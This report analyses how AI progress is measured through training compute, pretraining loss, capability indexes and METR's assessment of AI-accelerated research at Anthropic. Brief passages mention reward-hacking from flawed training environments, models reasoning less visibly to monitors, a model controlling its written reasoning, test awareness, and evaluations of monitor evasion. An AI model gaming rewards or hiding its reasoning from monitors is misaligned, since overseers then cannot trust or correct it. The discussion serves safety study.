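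The larger figure still correctly describes how much less compute the 2026 model needed than it would have with the old methods. It is misleading only as a forecast of what better algorithms would achieve if compute stopped growing. Ho and colleagues assume that k stays constant because they had too little data to test whether efficiency gains depend on scale.

### What reinforcement learning changed

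Using a single slope to relate capability to training compute made more sense when nearly all of that compute went into pretraining. In an article with writers from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI says that pretraining accounted for 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Since then, reinforcement learning has produced large gains with little extra compute.

The step from GPT-4o to the reasoning model o1 is the clearest example of capability rising more than training compute would predict. On its high-effort setting, o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond and 95% on MATH Level 5, compared with 48% and 50% for GPT-4o. Epoch AI's best guess is that the extra training took less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. On Denain's trend, 10% more compute would add half a point on GPQA Diamond, and o1's 29-point gain would need about 260 times the compute.

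OpenAI hasn't confirmed that o1 is built on GPT-4o, but the two likely share a base model because their pretraining losses are almost the same. The loss comparison comes from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 on figures from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The 260-fold figure overstates the general effect because reasoning helps most in mathematics and science. On the broader capability scale of Ho and colleagues, o1 scores 0.51 units above GPT-4o, equivalent to about a 21-fold increase in compute at the Llama slope. That is still far more than the compute actually added.

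Part of the gain comes from computation done while answering, which training compute does not include. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, points out that some newer models keep improving when they use more computation on a task than they did in training. Such a model has no single capability to plot against its training compute, since the result depends on how much computation the user is willing to use. Tools have a similar effect. Epoch AI finds that o3, the successor to o1, does significantly better with tools than without.

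R1-Zero is a useful second case because its developer, DeepSeek, disclosed more about it. Over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 71%. Epoch AI estimates that this stage used a fifth as much compute as pretraining the base model. That is more than the guess for o1, but still little compute for such a large gain.

GPT-4.5 had a large investment in pretraining, but GPT-5, which was trained differently, overtook it about six months later. GPT-4.5 came out after o1 and has a lower pretraining loss, yet Ho and colleagues place it at 2.09 on their capability scale, below o1 at 2.28. GPT-5 is at 2.65. Based on the Llama slope, closing the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 by increasing compute alone would take 28 times as much.

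OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-4.5 or GPT-5. Analysts at Epoch AI judged in 2025 that GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had concentrated on reinforcement learning with a smaller base model. The estimate that GPT-5 used a fifth of Grok 4's compute is consistent with this but doesn't confirm it. GPT-5 may also have benefited from compute that estimates of its own training don't include. Ho and colleagues think OpenAI may have partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5, and it could have done the same with GPT-5.

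Even without reinforcement learning, distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger "teacher" model) can make training compute a poor guide to capability. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019 that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Counting only DistilBERT's own training makes it look about 30 times as efficient as its teacher.

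Reinforcement learning can't keep producing gains with as little added compute as it needed at first. When Epoch AI wrote, compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining. If reasoning training started at 10% of pretraining compute, two tenfold increases would bring it to ten times pretraining compute in less than a year. After that, it can grow only as fast as the developer's supply of chips, and another tenfold increase takes far more compute than the first one did.

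It is less clear whether the returns also fall. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024 onwards), a LessWrong thread, examines ECI scores separately for each developer. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and each then stayed about constant. nostalgebraist suspects that both changes came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later. The data are sparse, and others attribute Anthropic's change to coding agents that speed up its research. If nostalgebraist is right, reinforcement learning lastingly increased the pace of improvement rather than causing a single jump, so a trend fitted to models from before the change would underestimate later ones.

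### What raw compute still predicts

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, which goes further than most outside estimates. 机器之心 reports a stronger claim from the same article, that even without any limit on its research, a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any training run above 10^26 FLOP.

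Public estimates support a milder version of this claim for the industry as a whole. If the compute of the largest runs grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold, algorithms account for 53% of the growth in effective compute, measured in logarithms. For Anthropic, the share could be much higher. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from mid-2024, used 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A 2026 model just under 10^26 FLOP would have used less than three times as much, which is growth of about 1.7-fold a year. With the same sixfold growth in efficiency, algorithms would account for 78% or more. But the estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is uncertain, and Anthropic's largest models may have used more than 10^26 FLOP.

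Kaplan also considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and the two views are compatible. Developers need compute to generate synthetic data, do reinforcement learning and run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Some of those algorithms would not exist without it, so dividing progress between compute and algorithms understates the role of compute. But these uses depend on the developer's total supply of compute, which the FLOP count of a released model doesn't measure.

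How useful FLOP counts are to an outsider comparing models depends mainly on how far apart the models were released. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a twofold lead in compute is offset by less than five months of progress in methods, and a tenfold lead by about 15 months. With threefold improvement, the tenfold lead would last 25 months, and with twentyfold only nine. FLOP counts are therefore close to meaningless for comparing models released two years apart, unless the difference in compute is very large.

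GPT-5 and Grok 4 came out in the same year and differ fivefold in training compute but hardly at all in capability. Compute estimates are also often wrong by a factor of three or more. A gap of less than about tenfold between two developers' models is therefore weak evidence about which is better. A much larger gap is still informative if both developers use similar methods and neither model learned from a stronger one. Epoch AI expects the most capable models to keep coming from developers that are among the biggest spenders on compute. That is plausible for a developer's total compute but, given what Anthropic has disclosed, less so for single training runs.

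The minimum compute needed for a given capability also falls as training methods improve. Denain found that models needed about 10^24 FLOP to do better than chance on GPQA Diamond with the methods of the time. If training efficiency improved sixfold each year, the same result would take about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP a year later and 2.8 × 10^22 the year after.

Training compute predicts performance best when the training method stays the same, as when a developer trains several small models to decide how large the final one should be. A scaling law can then forecast the final model's pretraining loss across several orders of magnitude of compute. Forecasting what the model will be able to do after reinforcement learning is harder, because the law covers only pretraining.

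## Is pretraining loss a better measure of progress?

Developers can use a scaling law to predict pretraining loss from compute, but they can also measure the loss of a finished base model directly. This measurement reflects improvements in data and methods, which a FLOP count leaves out. Leading developers used to keep their loss values secret because competitors could use them to judge how good a company's training methods are. OpenAI published its values on November 22, 2026, and Anthropic followed on December 4. The two companies disagree about how to use these values.

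### How log-perplexity works

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how loss is calculated from these probabilities. The tester gives the model "I really like" and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". After doing this for every token in a test text, the tester averages the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities. This average is the cross-entropy loss, also called log-perplexity.

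Suppose a model gives the three correct tokens of a very short text probabilities of 50%, 25% and 10%. Then

log-perplexity = (0.69 + 1.39 + 2.30) / 3 ≈ 1.46

The perplexity is e^1.46, or about 4.3, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.3 equally likely tokens. If it gave the third token a probability of 20% instead of 10%, the log-perplexity would fall to 1.23. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would have a log-perplexity of 0.

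Predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it. A program can use a language model's probabilities to give likely tokens short codes, and an ideal code needs a number of bits per token equal to the log-perplexity divided by ln 2. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that modern AI methods mostly use the intelligence that comes from training a model to compress a very large body of text.

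Pretraining loss reflects compute, data and algorithms together, because a larger run, better text and better methods all improve a model's predictions. Using it to measure progress doesn't require estimating the compute or the efficiency gain first. But the loss alone can't show where an improvement came from. A developer that tripled its compute could reach the same loss as one that found a training recipe three times as efficient.

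There is also evidence that loss tracks abilities. Du et al. (2024) tested pretrained models on 12 datasets and found that loss predicted performance regardless of model size or the amount of training text. On some tasks, models did no better than random guessing until their loss fell below a threshold that was the same for all of those tasks. These results are for models before any reinforcement learning.

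### What OpenAI published

OpenAI measured its models on a fixed set of code from its internal codebase, which outsiders can't have copied onto the web. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, the company had also used such code to test GPT-4.5, and kept its code repository out of that model's training data because public tests had become unreliable. The new chart covers 13 models since GPT-3.5. The table gives some of the values, along with any scores 机器之心 reports on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

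| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.732 | |

The differences in loss look small because the scale is logarithmic. A drop from 0.99 to 0.761 means that the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gives the correct token rose from 37% to 47%. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists the abilities that Pachocki associates with particular values, starting with fluent conversation at GPT-3.5's level. Overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that a model began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68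 and 0.70.

The last of these is a forecast that isn't based on an established rule. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. It is much easier to match abilities to losses after they have appeared than to predict the next ability.

Equal falls in loss are not equal amounts of progress either, because the same fall takes more compute when loss is closer to the scaling law's floor, E. E is unknown for OpenAI's code, but suppose for illustration that each tenfold increase in compute removes 29% of the loss above E, as in the Chinchilla scaling law. If E were 0.3, going from GPT-4o's 0.904 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 would be equivalent to increasing compute about 6 times. If E were 0.6, it would be equivalent to increasing compute about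 70 times. Loss can rank models trained on the same kind of data, but like test scores, it doesn't measure the distances between them in a useful unit.

Pachocki proposes using loss to slow development. Developers would adopt common limits on loss and other measurements, and each would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Loss suits this purpose because it summarises broad ability in one number and doesn't saturate as easily as a benchmark. Developers can also use it to anticipate abilities that nobody has tested for yet, before the model goes through reinforcement learning. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing the values gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

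### Why did loss fall faster in 2026?

OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed for most of three years and then dropped quickly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the published values, leaving out the unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The acceleration is between fourfold and tenfold, depending on how one fits the trend.

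The earlier rate averages very uneven progress. Most of the early fall came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 was still close to GPT-4 almost three years later, and that steady improvement began with GPT-5.3. The larger GPT-4.5 was an exception. So almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining.

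Forecasts depend heavily on the cause of the acceleration. At 0.156 a year, OpenAI's released models would fall from 0.761 to 0.70 by about April 2027, but at 0.022 a year they would not reach 0.70 until the second half of 2029.

One possible cause is that AI now does much of the research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR, in a separate study of Anthropic, found capabilities there advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025 and attributed most of the speedup to AI. A similar effect at OpenAI would explain only part of a sevenfold acceleration.

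In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) thinks public information already explains most of the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems with large runs, applied a backlog of ordinary improvements and used computing power it could not exploit before. GPT-6.2 Astra came five to six months after Spud. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three or four months, so OpenAI had time to scale up more than once, especially if runs overlapped. gw is not certain that this explanation is right, but thinks other explanations should be judged against it and criticises METR for leaving it out.

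The backlog explanation fits the shape of the curve well. If the fall were spread evenly over the time between GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 Astra, it would be about 0.04 a year, so neither of METR's two rates may reflect OpenAI's long-term pace. The explanation is testable because the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up its delayed improvements, but is more likely to stay fast if AI-assisted research is the main cause.

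Third, part of the break may come from the measurement. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for GPT-4o's new way of splitting text into tokens. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens under the old method and GPT-4 has an average loss of 0.91 per token, for a total of 910. If the new method needs only 950 tokens for the same text, a model that predicts the text equally well will have a loss of 910 / 950 = 0.96 per token. If OpenAI made no correction, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would in this example be equivalent to 0.86 per old token.

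An uncorrected change of this kind would have hidden real progress in 2024 and exaggerated the later acceleration. It could not have produced the fall from o3's 0.902 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 unless OpenAI changed its tokens again in a way that lowered the loss.

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. Every model predicts the same text, which should cancel much of the random error in comparisons between them, and a fall of 0.14 seems too large to be noise. The bigger danger is that the text is unrepresentative. Ord also objects that recent models train on more code, so a test on code would exaggerate their general improvement. The researcher Vladimir Ivanov measured perplexity on web text, code and miscellaneous text for a group of open-weight models, and the three sets of results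 correlated strongly. This is reassuring, although OpenAI's private codebase may be more unusual than any of these texts.

### Does Anthropic's curve show the same break?

Anthropic's curve offers a partial check, because the company had no comparable plateau. The values below come from 机器之心's account of Kaplan's post.

| Anthropic model | Date | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | |
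| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
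| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

As Faisal explains, each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Claude 1's loss of 0.313 is less than half that of OpenAI's best internal model, but this doesn't show that Claude 1 is the better predictor.

METR has since added to its analysis that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026. The change is less clear than OpenAI's, perhaps partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before then. It fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, and by about 0.043 a year from Mythos Preview to the internal model of November. But this apparent doubling depends on the internal model, which is unreleased. Fable 5.2's loss is only 0.013 below Mythos Preview's, about half the fall to the internal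 model.

A developer that improved its base models more steadily therefore shows at most a modest break, which supports the idea that much of OpenAI's sudden fall was catching up. AI-assisted research may also have sped up both companies somewhat, but a few models over seven months aren't enough to measure that effect.

### Why capability scores didn't jump as well

If loss measures something close to intelligence, a sevenfold acceleration should also appear in capability scores. METR found no corresponding break in the ECI or in its own METR Capability Index. Capability scores have also accelerated without a matching improvement in loss. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an acceleration in the best ECI score to April 2024, two years earlier, and OpenAI's loss then stayed flat for well over a year.

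Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed an explanation in a research note on December 5, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Models differ in how well they predict a single token, which loss measures, and in how well they use many output tokens to work through a problem. Both capability indexes let a model write at length before answering, so a model that improves at the second skill can score higher while its loss stays the same.

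The balance between better prediction and longer reasoning has changed across OpenAI's models. From GPT-4o to o3, nearly all the progress was in using more tokens, and the AECI score rose by 22 points while loss fell by 0.002. In 2026, better prediction contributed much more. If its contribution grew just as gains from longer reasoning slowed, the capability indexes could have kept rising at a similar pace throughout.

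The explanation is plausible but convenient, since it needs one source of progress to speed up at about the time the other slowed down. METR presents it as a hypothesis in a note, a format it reviews less thoroughly than its reports. A good check would be to test old and new models without letting them write out any reasoning. If the hypothesis is right, those scores should show a break in 2026. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI has found that models can do more tasks without written reasoning as loss falls, which is consistent with the hypothesis.

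### Anthropic's objections to a limit on loss

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

Loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5, which had an AECI score of 137, but allowed o3, which scored 149. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their AECI scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. The mismatch was still present in 2026, when Anthropic's internal model of August had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but a slightly lower capability score. This is a strong argument against a limit on loss alone, but a weaker one against the limits Pachocki proposed, which would also include other measurements.

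The second drawback is that a developer could easily make its loss look worse. Everyone wants a low loss when it is only a measure of progress, but under a limit on loss, a high value lets a developer continue. Developers normally shrink the adjustments to a model's parameters towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. Kaplan's examples of distortion include changing how they do this, adding other training objectives and testing the model on text in an unfamiliar format. None of these has to weaken the model after reinforcement learning. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a developer gives up almost nothing by worsening it, whereas lowering a capability score would require it to make its product worse or lie about the result.

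The average loss is very sensitive to rare tokens, which makes it particularly easy to distort. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.76, and its developer trains it to give one ordinary token in every hundred a probability of one in a million. Each of those tokens then has a loss of 13.8, and the average rises to about 0.89. On paper, that would erase most of OpenAI's progress since GPT-4o, although the model might be just as useful. An auditor could probably detect something this crude by looking at individual tokens, but a change in the training schedule would be harder to identify as manipulation.

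Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. They could start with a smaller, cheaper base model and train it much more afterwards, or move ordinary text prediction into the later stage, where the limit doesn't apply. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds another of Anthropic's points, that developers could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

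Anthropic considers heavy reinforcement learning the riskier route. The company runs thousands of training environments, and a mistake in how one rewards a model can teach the model to pursue high scores by undesirable means. In an automated audit of four models that went through later training together, those with stronger base models had lower (better) misalignment scores. The scores were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

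Kaplan describes this evidence as preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested. The comparison is also indirect, because it covers base models of different strength that had broadly similar later training, whereas the worry is about a weak base model given far more reinforcement learning than usual.

Improving the base model also carries risks, because a stronger one may do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which makes it harder to monitor. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat less readable, and Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked to. Kaplan expects the models used as monitors to improve as well, and judges that limiting only pretraining would be more dangerous overall, though the published evidence doesn't settle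 this.

Anthropic would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. Both companies have agreed to let independent evaluators work inside them and test unreleased models.

### How much can models improve at a fixed loss?

The value of a limit depends on how fast models would keep improving after reaching it. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates this from 19 open-weight reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. It uses a linear formula to predict a model's ECI score from its release date and the log-perplexity of its base model. The formula fits the data well (R² = 0.90).

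At the same perplexity, a model released a year later scored 6.9 points higher (95% range: 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so the gain at fixed perplexity was 52% as large as their yearly improvement (95% range: 35% to 75%). If this result carried over to the leading closed models, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov considers it far from certain that the result would carry over, because developers under a limit would put much more effort into everything the limit didn't cover.

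The few values available for closed models suggest that the share could be higher. OpenAI gained 22 points in about 11 months between GPT-4o and o3, at almost constant loss. Anthropic gained 10.5 points in eight months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with no change in loss. Both rates are well above Ivanov's 6.9 points a year. But these gains came when reinforcement learning for reasoning was new and cheap to expand, so they may not be repeatable.

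The estimate for open models could also overstate real progress. If developers increasingly tuned these models to benchmarks, ECI scores would rise at a fixed perplexity without an equal gain in usefulness. And some of the models may have learned from stronger closed models, an advantage the leading developers wouldn't have.

### What a fair comparison between developers would need

Mowshowitz thinks it is fine for now if loss values can't be compared between companies, since the most important information is how each company's own models change over time. But a shared limit would require comparable values. If OpenAI stopped at a loss of 0.70 on its own code, no one could work out the matching value on Anthropic's scale.

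The first requirement is a common test text that no developer has trained on. Ivanov used only text from after the models' knowledge cutoffs, so it could not have been copied directly into their training data. Testers would have to keep the text private and replace it as newer models arrived, running some old models on both versions to make the results comparable. The text should also cover several kinds of writing, because Ivanov found weaker correlations between individual datasets than between broad mixtures. AI-written text would complicate the comparison, since a model may be unusually good at predicting the output of related models.

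Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes in the text, instead of the number of tokens, would remove the effect of splitting the text into tokens differently. The testers would also have to give every model the same formatting and the same amount of earlier text, because both affect predictions. A model trained to generate text in some way other than predicting one token at a time might need a separate procedure.

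Developers would have to agree on when to measure pretraining loss. The natural point is after the final pretraining adjustments and before reinforcement learning, but the two stages may overlap, and a developer could delay some of the adjustments on purpose. Measuring several checkpoints and inspecting the training records would make a deliberate delay harder to hide.

An independent party would then have to run the test on base models, which companies normally don't release. The evaluators that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to let in could do this without publishing the models or their details. Raschka would like OpenAI's chart redrawn with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. If evaluators recorded compute alongside loss, they could also tell whether a lower loss came from a larger run or a better recipe.

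## How much does compute for experiments speed up research?

A developer finds better training recipes by experimenting. A researcher codes an idea, such as a new way to filter the training text. The team trains one small model with the change and one without, then compares their losses. If the change helps, they repeat the comparison with larger models before deciding whether to use it in the final run. Experiment throughput is the number of informative experiments a developer completes in a given time.

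### What sets the pace

Suppose a developer has 50,000 H100s for experiments and 500 researchers, or 100 chips per researcher. At 40% utilisation, a test run of 10^21 FLOP takes those 100 chips about seven hours, and a run of 10^22 FLOP takes almost three days. Suppose also that writing the code takes three days in both cases. The researcher can write the next experiment while the last one runs, so the slower step determines how often they can complete an experiment.

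If AI makes coding ten times as fast, a researcher who needs only the small runs can do ten times as many experiments. A researcher who needs the larger runs can do only about 4% more, because the chips were already in use nearly all the time.

Researchers usually share chips, which adds waiting time. In the simplest queueing model, jobs arrive at random, vary randomly in length and run one at a time. The average wait is the average run length multiplied by u / (1 − u), where u is the share of time the chips are busy. If runs average seven hours, the average wait is 28 hours when the chips are busy 80% of the time and five and a half days when they are busy 95% of the time. Real clusters run many jobs at once, which shortens waits, but waits still grow steeply as a cluster fills up, so keeping every chip busy can slow research down.

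Throughput also depends on how well small runs predict large ones. Suppose one idea in ten helps at large scale, and small runs pass 80% of the good ideas but also 20% of the useless ones. Out of 100 ideas, 8 good and 18 useless ones go on to a larger run. If a larger run uses ten times as much compute as a small one, the developer needs the compute of 360 small runs to find 8 improvements. If small runs passed only 5% of the useless ideas, it would need the compute of about 225, so the better test has the same effect as 60% more compute.

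### What developers disclose

A developer could measure most of this from its own records. Its job scheduler can log how many chips each run used, how long it waited and how long it took. The developer can also compare small runs with the larger ones that followed to see how often an apparent improvement failed to carry over. Coding time is harder to measure, and deciding which experiments were informative takes judgement.

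Very little data on this is public. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, values OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents at the prices customers pay. Both figures describe coding, the easiest part of research to measure.

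Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose making such disclosures routine. Each company would log every job's chip-hours, purpose, user and chip type, and publish totals by category. They think extra auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. These totals would show how much compute goes to research, but not how many useful experiments it makes possible.

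The best-known outside estimate of the split, Epoch AI's *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025), put OpenAI's compute spending that year at about $7 billion, with about $5 billion for research and training and $2 billion for serving users. Most of the $5 billion paid for experiments and unreleased models rather than the final training runs of released models.

Those proportions may have changed, because user numbers and budgets have grown greatly. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* finds that OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year. But final training runs probably still take a small share of Anthropic's compute spending. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million. That is 1.4% of the nearly $10 billion that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in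 the third quarter of 2026.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside look at a developer's research speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, and did about as much work as two and a half full-time employees. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

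METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's capability index, AECI. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

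The estimate depends partly on which models are included. Mowshowitz notes that it rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 when Anthropic's newest internal models were added. Including models from all developers lowers it to 1.4. METR says this may be because the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Some speedup seems likely, but the public data aren't enough to tell a modest one from a doubling.

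METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to the first speedup in late 2025. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life".

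The 80% is much harder to check than the twofold speedup. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying that the information could speed up other developers. That reason is credible, since competitors would want details of what works in training. But Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says that METR's reasons for crediting AI were among the redactions. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

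METR took no payment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how its compute was divided between capabilities and safety.

The rival explanation from nostalgebraist, that Anthropic sped up because it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning, doesn't depend on AI assistance. OpenAI sped up similarly in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to be the cause. METR's distinction between the first speedup and the continuing one is a possible reply, but outsiders can't see the redacted evidence, so they have to take the 80% largely on trust.

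### A formula for labour and compute

To work out how much experiments contribute, one needs a model of how researchers and chips combine. Ryan Greenblatt proposed a simple one in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

rate of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Software progress means better algorithms and training methods. Labour is measured by how fast employees work, so it rises fourfold if AI assistance helps as much as having every employee think, write and hold meetings four times as fast. Hiring four times as many people would help much less.

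The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the rate of progress. Doubling research compute alone multiplies the rate by 2^0.45, or 1.37. This result depends heavily on the exponents, which Greenblatt chose by judgement rather than measurement. Greenblatt considers compute exponents as low as 0.3 and as high as 0.7 somewhat plausible. With those values, doubling research compute speeds up software progress by 23% and 62%, respectively.

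Greenblatt also assumes that about two-thirds of AI progress comes from algorithms and a third from larger training runs. Suppose AI makes labour four times as fast and nothing else changes. Software progress is then 4^0.55 ≈ 2.15 times as fast, and

overall progress = 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3 ≈ 1.75 times as fast

To double overall progress, software progress has to be 2.5 times as fast. If labour alone provides this speedup, labour has to be about 5.3 times as fast.

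Cotra reaches a similar range using equal exponents for labour and compute. Making software progress two to three times as fast then requires labour to be four to nine times as fast. Cotra adds that faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour uplift has to keep growing to sustain the new pace. The required uplift may have reached about tenfold by October 2026. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about twelvefold.

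Self-reports are a weak check because people are bad at judging their own speed. In an early-2025 experiment by METR, software developers thought AI had sped them up by about 20% when it had slowed them down by about 20%. Anthropic's staff had more experience with AI, but their answers could still be far off.

Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, estimated the uplift from the amount of code instead. If researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and they now produce eight times as much code and no more of anything else, their total output rises by a factor of 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8. The result barely changes with how well code and other work substitute for each other. If they substitute poorly, researchers shift their time to other work, so producing eight times as much code requires a very large speedup in coding. That speedup frees a lot of time, and the total gain is again near 2.8.

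The extra code may be worth less than the old code, however. AI may write more lines for the same function, and researchers may build things they would once have skipped. If AI code is 1.83 times as long, Kwa's estimate falls to about twofold. Kwa settles on roughly 2.5 but says others at METR disagree. Greenblatt's formula implies that an uplift of 2.8 with no extra compute would make overall progress only about 1.5 times as fast. Help with tasks other than coding would speed progress further, and AI use was still growing when METR visited, but Kwa's figure is well below the fivefold or tenfold uplift that a doubling seems to need.

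### Does compute deserve part of the credit?

Extra research compute could fill that gap. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Tadepalli (2026) objects in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that research compute may have grown faster. Researchers who produce more ideas need more chips to test them. If AI makes labour K times as productive and the price per chip stays the same however many the developer buys, Greenblatt's formula implies that the developer does best to multiply its research compute by K as well.

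Software progress is then K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K times as fast. Measured in logarithms, labour provides 55% of the gain and compute 45%. Applied to the 80% that METR credits to AI, this gives

AI: 0.80 × 0.55 = 44%

research compute: 0.80 × 0.45 = 36%

The remaining 20% still comes from other causes. To double overall progress, labour would need an uplift of only 2.5 instead of 5.3, which happens to be Kwa's estimate.

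Interviews with Anthropic's staff give this account some support. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, quotes one researcher who was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", no longer on code. Another said they could "spam 10 ideas" and see what works.

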